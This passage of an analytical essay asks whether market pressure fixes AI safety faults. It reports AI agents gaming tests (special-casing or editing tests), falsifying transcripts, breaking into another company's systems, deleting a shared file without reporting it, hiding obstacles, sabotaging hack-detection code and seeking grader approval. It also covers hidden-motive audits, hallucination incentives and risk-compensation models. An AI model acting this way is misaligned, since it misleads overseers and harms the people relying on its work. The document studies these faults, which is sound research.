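Researchers have to test these tools on models in which they have planted something to find. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an AI investigator equipped with NLAs identified the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is a clear improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to have a hidden motive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis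 for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons, which need no extra training to use, also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Researchers can check a planted motive against the training that produced it, but they can't do this for a real one. Similarly, anyone can compare a quotation an NLA invents with the conversation, but there is no text to check when the NLA describes an intention or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. A result that shows no misalignment is even harder to interpret. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is hopeful that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

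Investigators do not always get the chance to read a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not run the main model involved, and Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

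## Cheating and invented facts, faults that customers notice

Customers will sooner or later notice a program that does not work or an invented court case, though they may never find out that a model has a hidden aim. Cheating on tasks and inventing facts are safety problems because people increasingly rely on work they have not checked. These faults also annoy buyers, so if commercial pressure can remove any safety problem, it should remove these two.

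So far it has worked unevenly. In one independent test from late 2026, the best models hardly ever cheated, while others cheated in more than half of their runs. Models differ almost as widely in how often they guess when they don't know something, and the company that does best at avoiding one fault does badly on the other.

### How coding agents cheat

A coding agent is a model that reads files, writes code and runs it, repeating these steps until it treats the job as finished. Developers train agents partly with verifiable rewards, which here depend on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. The tests cover only a few cases, which makes reward hacking possible.

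Suppose an agent is asked to write a program that sorts lists, and the only test supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. The agent can get the full reward with a useless program that returns 1, 2, 3 for that input and does nothing with any other list. Programmers call this special-casing the test.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a passage of reasoning from an OpenAI model during training, ending with "Let's hack." The model's program kept running out of time. The model noticed that the tests only started the program and checked what it returned, so it planned to make the program return success immediately whenever the input was empty.

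Agents can also edit the tests, or find the answer somewhere they were not meant to look, such as the published repair for the bug they are supposed to fix. The US standards agency NIST calls this second kind of cheating "solution contamination."

Cheating pays best on tasks that the model cannot do. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem honestly 5% of the time, while a cheat gets past the tests 90% of the time. If the developer catches a share d of the successful cheats and gives them no reward, cheating still earns more than honest work when:

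0.9 × (1 − d) > 0.05

d < 0.94

If a caught cheat earns no points, the developer would have to catch about 94% of cheats for honesty to score better than cheating. If a caught cheat loses a point, catching about 47% is enough, so a penalty can make up for a mediocre detector. But training against the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide it, according to Intelligibberish's *Punish an AI for Cheating and It Learns to Hide* (2026).

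Customers complain about cheating, but they complain more about other faults. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, compared with 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people can only report what they notice. A deleted file is obvious at once, whereas a program with special code for the customer's tests will pass them and may not fail until weeks later. Complaints therefore probably push developers hardest to fix the cheats that are easiest to notice.

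### What developers say they have reduced

Anthropic used reduced cheating as a selling point when it launched Claude 4 in May 2025. *Introducing Claude 4* said that the new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that especially invite them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the reasoning model's answers to a large set of realistic ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8% for o3. Deception here included claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

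Both companies ran these tests themselves, on tasks they chose. Still, they evidently expected customers to care about the results, since they included them in product launches alongside the usual coding scores.

Progress on one form of cheating does not guarantee progress on a similar one. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This was an easy fix in the product where programmers would be most likely to notice the problem, but customers who build their own agents on the same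 models may have to write similar instructions themselves.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Anthropic has a stronger reason to prevent cheating than programmers' annoyance. In November 2025, its researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research reported that a model which learns to cheat can start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model some ways of cheating, through either invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

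At about the point when the model learned to cheat, tests also showed more misbehaviour of other kinds, which its training had never rewarded. The model cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

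The researchers found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and that safety training on more varied tasks helped too. The oddest remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that has permission learns only a trick for that exercise.

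Inoculation prompting requires almost no extra resources, and Anthropic said it had begun to use it. But customers' complaints would never have led a developer to it, because it doesn't reduce the cheating they complain about. It is also only a partial remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites later work in which models trained this way still picked up undesirable behaviour.

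The experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. However, pretraining data now includes a great deal about reward hacking, and the training tasks were real.

According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic later paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models. Pausing training is far more expensive than adding a line to a prompt.

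### Rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Independent measurements make it possible to compare companies. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the fuller ranking and describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

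| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. The uncertainty is therefore large, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. This makes the exact order near the top unreliable, but it cannot explain the gap of more than 50 points between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

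These results are the best evidence that developers can reduce cheating when they try. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Google comparison is less fair because Flash models are smaller and cheaper.

A low rate of cheating in one test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and warned that the monitor probably missed some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. AISI also noted that the harm can grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging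 and harder to detect.

Agents can cheat much more often in teams than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A customer who deploys hundreds of agents therefore cannot rely on a rate that Gray Swan measured one agent at a time.

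### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can also stop cheating for a reason its developer would not like. Preference training can teach a model to flatter human raters. Reinforcement learning may teach it, more generally, to work out what earns a high score from the grader, often a program or another model, and do that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to spot because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty.

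The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

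| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. On 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Their choices between authorities that did not grade them changed comparatively little.

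These versions of o3 came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so they are not the o3 that customers used. The effect may also not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

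Cheating and grader-pleasing are linked. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training against cheating might not undo this. A reward-seeking model could learn only that graders penalise cheating in certain situations, and keep cheating in others. Because a public tracker is also a kind of grader, the model would then score well on it.

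### Why varied training may favour this

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a theory of why such habits spread. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

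In a simplified example of the mechanism, a model can earn reward either with a trick that works in one environment or with a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. The general strategy starts out a thousandth as common as the trick. Each training run in which a strategy can earn reward multiplies that strategy's odds by e^0.01, and there are 1,000 runs in total.

With one environment, both strategies gain from all 1,000 runs, and their relative odds do not change:

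0.001 × e^(10 − 10) = 0.001

With ten environments, each local trick gains from only 100 runs, while the general strategy still gains from all 1,000:

0.001 × e^(10 − 1) ≈ 8

The general strategy is now about eight times as common as any local trick. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, similarly found that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds the main condition, that what a model learns in one environment must carry over to the others. Otherwise, the general strategy loses its advantage.

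A trait can even spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Only an action's quality affects its reward, but better actions are more likely to have an unrelated trait. Training that favours good actions can therefore make the trait more common. If such a trait came with better performance, a developer looking only at test scores would have no reason to notice it.

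If the theory is right, commercial pressure both discourages and encourages cheating. Customers want models that cheat less, but they also want one model that can do many kinds of work, which gives developers a reason to train on as many environments as possible.

### Why models guess

Invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations, have a simpler explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models are bound to make some mistakes and that the usual tests then reward guessing.

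Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from anything else it has learned. It also has little chance of learning a birthday that appears only once in its training data. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model is 20% confident in its best guess. On average, the guess earns:

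(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.2

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs three points, the result changes:

(0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2

If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above k / (k + 1), which is 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can answer or abstain accordingly. They do not think a few extra hallucination tests will help much while the best-known tests keep rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

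OpenAI's own models show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and declined the rest. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors. The smaller GPT-5 scores higher with any penalty k for which:

22 − 26k > 24 − 75k

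k > 2 / 49 ≈ 0.04

A penalty of one twentieth of a point would have reversed the order.

### Why leading models still differ so much

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model guessed wrong out of all those it did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm did not run all the models at the same effort setting, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 55-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

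The rate does not show how many errors a user will meet, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess on. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, making about 24 errors. Another answers 45 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, making about two. The first is 15 points more accurate, but if each error subtracts one point, the second scores higher, 43 to 36. Someone preparing a court filing should prefer the second model, though someone looking for ideas may prefer the first.

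Buyers also struggle to see the difference without checking each fact, and most people choose a model for many reasons. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in the same month that it measured the 59% rate. OpenAI's researchers had explained how to discourage guessing more than a year earlier, so the company knew of the remedy. It has not said why the fault remained, but it may have judged that caution would lose too many correct answers, or that agents able to search the web have less need to rely on memory.

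Fixing one fault does not seem to fix the other. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test and the highest guessing rate of these four models, while Google's Gemini 4 models guess less and cheat more. A general improvement in honesty would probably have lowered both rates. The pattern is consistent with each company measuring and penalizing different faults, but the companies disclose too little about their training to confirm this. A software company may reasonably choose Astra and a law firm Argon, but neither purchase gives the seller much reason to fix the fault its customer can tolerate.

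## The argument over seeking safety that pays

If customer complaints can push developers to fix some faults, researchers might do more good by looking for safety methods that also sell. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, makes this case in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) and *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025).

AE Studio assumes that competition will continue, because it thinks appeals to caution can't stop the demand for more capable AI. A careless developer has no reason to avoid a safety method with no alignment tax, but no reason to adopt it either, so AE Studio prefers methods with a negative tax. The ideal method would prevent catastrophe and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it. AE Studio accepts that no such method exists yet, and that RLHF, its main example of a negative tax, probably won't work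 on much more powerful systems.

Many researchers seem open to seeking safety methods that also improve performance. AE Studio surveyed over 100 alignment researchers who had grants. About 65% disagreed that alignment research and improving capabilities are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also improve capabilities.

The 2025 essay compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Many buyers now choose solar because it is cheap, whatever they think about the climate. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, written for conservative readers, instead compares alignment to the F-16, a light fighter plane that military leaders at first dismissed.

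One weakness of the solar comparison is that AI developers can often separate the profitable part of a safety method from the rest, while nobody can buy a solar panel without the part that makes it clean. Developers can train a model to be helpful without training it to be harmless, or reward reasoning steps without having people approve them. Solar power also became cheap partly through government support, as the essay acknowledges. AE Studio wants similar help for alignment, including grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts.

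### Ten examples of safety that pays

The 2025 essay lists ten research results as evidence that safety methods can improve performance. Some are poor examples even as AE Studio summarizes them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, for instance, averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. The averaged model kept much of the alignment and lost less of its earlier ability, so averaging reduced the alignment tax but did not make it negative.

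*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* has a model write many answers to a planning problem, then combine and refine them. This method solves more problems than simpler ones do with the same amount of computation. AE Studio calls this aligning the way a model reasons, but a better search for answers would help with a harmful plan as much as a harmless one.

Aligner is a better example. It is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest. It works with many models and does not change their parameters, so the development tax should be low, although running a second model on every answer takes extra compute.

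All ten are research results, and the 2024 essay does not show that competition forced companies to adopt any of them. RLHF remains its only strong case of forced adoption. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that process supervision, which rewards each step of reasoning, improves both capabilities and safety. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it used process supervision for o1, so the model's success is weak evidence for the method.

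### What the commenters disputed

Most commenters on the 2024 essay agreed that one project can advance both safety and performance, but they disagreed about whether that makes the tax negative.

One proposal is to have an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent could check whether the action would work, what it would cost and whether it was ethical. Thinking ahead improves performance, but the ethical check takes a little extra time and doesn't increase profit, so a developer could drop it and keep the other two.

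AE Studio replied that some methods can serve either safety or capability, while others, such as RLHF, inherently improve both. The commenter doubted this even for RLHF, because a model trained only to be helpful would probably be more capable. AE Studio answered that RLHF explains much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. This fairly defends RLHF as a whole, but the commenter was comparing it with helpful-only RLHF. Anthropic's experiments support the commenter, since harmlessness training made its models somewhat less helpful.

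Another commenter raised opportunity cost. Suppose a company spends $1 million on alignment and its model gains two points on a benchmark. If the same money would have bought five points through ordinary research, the company has given up three. AE Studio answered that alignment might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a particular ability. This is possible, but a company would need to compare alignment with ordinary research before it had a commercial reason to choose alignment.

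The most important objection is that making AI more useful on average does not make safe advanced AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 months to build and a safe one 150. A new alignment method then speeds up all AI development, cutting both times by 10%:

dangerous system: 100 × 0.9 = 90 months

safe system: 150 × 0.9 = 135 months

The method has made AI research more productive, so its tax is negative. But the safe system still takes 45 months longer, and the dangerous one now arrives ten months sooner. AE Studio agreed that a negative tax of this kind is not enough. It wants methods that draw developers towards safe systems and away from other ways of getting the same performance. Most of its examples don't meet this much harder standard.

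Another critic argued that RLHF makes things worse by hiding faults. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people recognize as bad, so developers may think they are making progress on dangers that people would not recognize. AE Studio replied that without such training, models would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. Both points can be true, because training can reduce misuse today and still falsely reassure developers about a more capable model.

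AE Studio also assumes that performance is the main obstacle to adoption. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but suggests it may be less than half of the explanation.

One problem with subsidies, raised in comments on the 2025 essay, is that companies could collect them for ordinary capabilities research by describing it as safety work, and a government might not be able to tell the difference.

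### How to tell safety from capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure that difference. The paper uses the term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can improve its score just by training a bigger model.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination gave each model a single capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

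With only two tests that tend to rise together, the method gives each a weight of about 0.71. A model with rescaled scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would have a capability score of:

(0.71 × 1.2) + (0.71 × 0.8) ≈ 1.4

Suppose this is model D in a group of four, which also take two safety tests where higher scores are safer:

| Model | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 | 30 | 90 |
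| B | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 0.7 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 1.4 | 60 | 60 |

Ren and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

On test X, only C and D are out of order, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. On test Y the sum is 18, and the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Test X mostly measures capability, while models do worse on test Y as they become more capable.

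The real benchmarks varied just as widely. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people should like | 78.7% |
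| Calibration error on MMLU | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. More capable models were better at recognizing right and wrong in ETHICS but tended to behave worse in MACHIAVELLI, so a test of moral knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of behaviour.

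Even a small change in how researchers measure a property can matter. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of a model's probabilities, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 95% of the time. Lower scores are better:

first model: (0.60 − 0.60)² + (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.24

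second model: (0.95 − 0.90)² + (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.05

The second model gets a much better Brier score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that will remain as models improve. This is sensible advice for deciding where extra safety research is most needed. But a high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless. A doctor is better off with a model that avoids medical misconceptions, whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training budget. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. The correlations were measured on models available by 2024,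 and new training methods can change them.

The method could help AE Studio's case if researchers used it to test individual techniques. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability comes with five extra points of safety, and a new technique adds one point of capability and 12 of safety. The capability gain would explain five of the 12 points, so the other seven are evidence that the technique improves safety independently of capability. If the technique had added only five points of safety, a government that funds alignment research would have a good reason not to subsidize it.

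### When a safety advance raises risk

Even a genuine safety improvement can fail to reduce risk if developers respond by building more dangerous systems. Researchers looked for the same effect, called risk compensation, in drivers with anti-lock brakes. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how it could happen with just one AI company and no competition.

In its model, outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses a level of capability C. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so capability makes catastrophe more likely and safety work makes it less likely. The company values survival at C + k and catastrophe at 0. The constant k is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximizes:

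e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in capability raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The company does best where these are equal, which gives:

C = S − k

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is less than k, the company builds nothing. With k at 1, more safety work has these effects:

| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability had stayed at 1 |
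|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival to 78% if the company did not react. Instead, the company triples capability, and the chance falls to 47%. The company considers this worthwhile because its expected value rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

In this model, safety work raises risk whenever S is at least k and k is positive, meaning the company prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. That covers almost any sane company, but the result also depends on the unrealistic assumption that more capability is always worth having. Suppose capability above 3 adds no value. Then the company stops at 3, and increasing safety work to 8 raises the chance of survival to e^(−3/8), or 69%. At 16 it reaches 83%. Safety work at first increases risk by making the technology worth using, then reduces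 it once users have little more to gain from recklessness. The essay suggests that aviation followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

Commenters doubted that the danger applies to AI today, because developers do not seem to be holding back much for safety reasons. A company already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to better safety. The essay's author largely agreed, but expected this to change if companies could build systems with enormous benefits and obvious dangers.

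Competition can strengthen the effect. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which several companies choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how competition can cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough that every company can use. The breakthrough would make everyone's systems safer at the same performance, but each company can then take more risk to beat its rivals.

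The effect of a safety advance on risk depends on how close companies are to the highest performance they can practically reach. At that limit, the advance always reduces risk because companies cannot turn the extra safety into performance. It may therefore help most when companies are reckless and least when they are somewhat careful. In the model, total risk can rise only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Losing part of the safety benefit is a more realistic concern.

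Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the alignment tax its own place in a similar model:

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The parameter A is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly safety improves with more compute, and θ is the tax. Safety means the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. If performance doubles and safety spending stays the same, a θ of 1 halves those odds to 4.5, or an 82% chance. A θ of −1 doubles them to 18, or about 95%.

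AE Studio in effect hopes to make θ negative. Jensen and colleagues think this could happen where the market rewards only safe products. For example, nobody would buy self-driving cars that crashed often. A negative θ is less plausible where a disaster would mostly hurt people who are not customers.

Cheaper compute can make a race safer even when the tax is positive, provided the tax is moderate and safety research benefits enough from the same compute. When identical companies compete, this happens if the tax θ is below α/β, where α and β are how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. If both improve with the square root of compute, the threshold is 1.

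Other models suggest that safety work achieves less when companies keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, they get there in 18 months, devote 5% of their compute to safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote 25% to safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. Placing a common limit on how much compute they use for capability research lowers it to 4.1% and extends the time to 69 months. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

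Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that companies spend a smaller share of their resources on safety as more competitors join, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. There is also some experimental evidence that competition affects behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind in a simulated race made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. However, a game is only a rough guide to how a large company would act.

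### Whether RLHF sped up dangerous AI

RLHF is the best real-world test of these worries, because it made AI more useful and safety researchers helped develop it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

He thought researchers needed a basic method for learning from human judgement before they could study harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts. Working systems also let researchers see how RLHF fails instead of arguing about it in theory.

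Christiano gave several reasons to think the harm was small. Other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and training on good examples worked nearly as well. Keeping AI less useful might also have only delayed investment, which would then have arrived in a rush when people noticed what the models could do. He compared keeping AI less useful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will be more painful and people will turn against them.

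A critic commenting on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first thought this was unreasonable, then found that the critic was counting $200–500 billion of total investment in a year. The extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that total, which he was probably happy to accept.

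They still disagreed about what it meant. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to 16, mainly because the extra money would go more directly towards building powerful AI. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people had underestimated earlier models. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

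The evidence on whether RLHF was replaceable is mixed. Evaluators clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations, which suggests that Christiano underestimated RLHF. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively in early 2023 and apparently had not been trained with RLHF. But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

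If other developers would soon have adopted RLHF without Christiano's help, he did little harm, but he also deserves less credit for the benefits. The same reasoning applies to AE Studio's strategy, because the more profitable a safety method is, the more likely someone would have developed it for the money. Safety researchers can still make a difference by finding it sooner or by making its safety benefits harder to remove. Christiano warned against treating every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to justify their work by the failures it would address, such as wrong answers that people cannot easily check.

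## Risks that commercial pressure does not reach

Customers put pressure on a developer by complaining or leaving, and they can do neither about a harm they never see. A developer has a financial reason to prevent a harm only if it expects to lose more from the harm than prevention costs. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident by p, the accident would do damage L, and the developer would bear a share s of that damage. The safeguard pays for itself when:

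p × L × s > yearly cost of the safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average, it prevents $1 billion of damage a year, 20 times its cost. But if the developer would pay for only 2% of the damage, the safeguard saves the developer $20 million a year, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

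The share s is small when a harm falls on outsiders, as it did with CFC refrigerants. A developer can also underestimate p, because it has little experience of rare accidents and none of dangers that will appear only in more capable models, and its tests may miss some behaviour. We can therefore judge whether commercial pressure will reach a risk by asking who gets hurt, how often, how capable a model must be to cause the harm, and whether a test would catch the problem.

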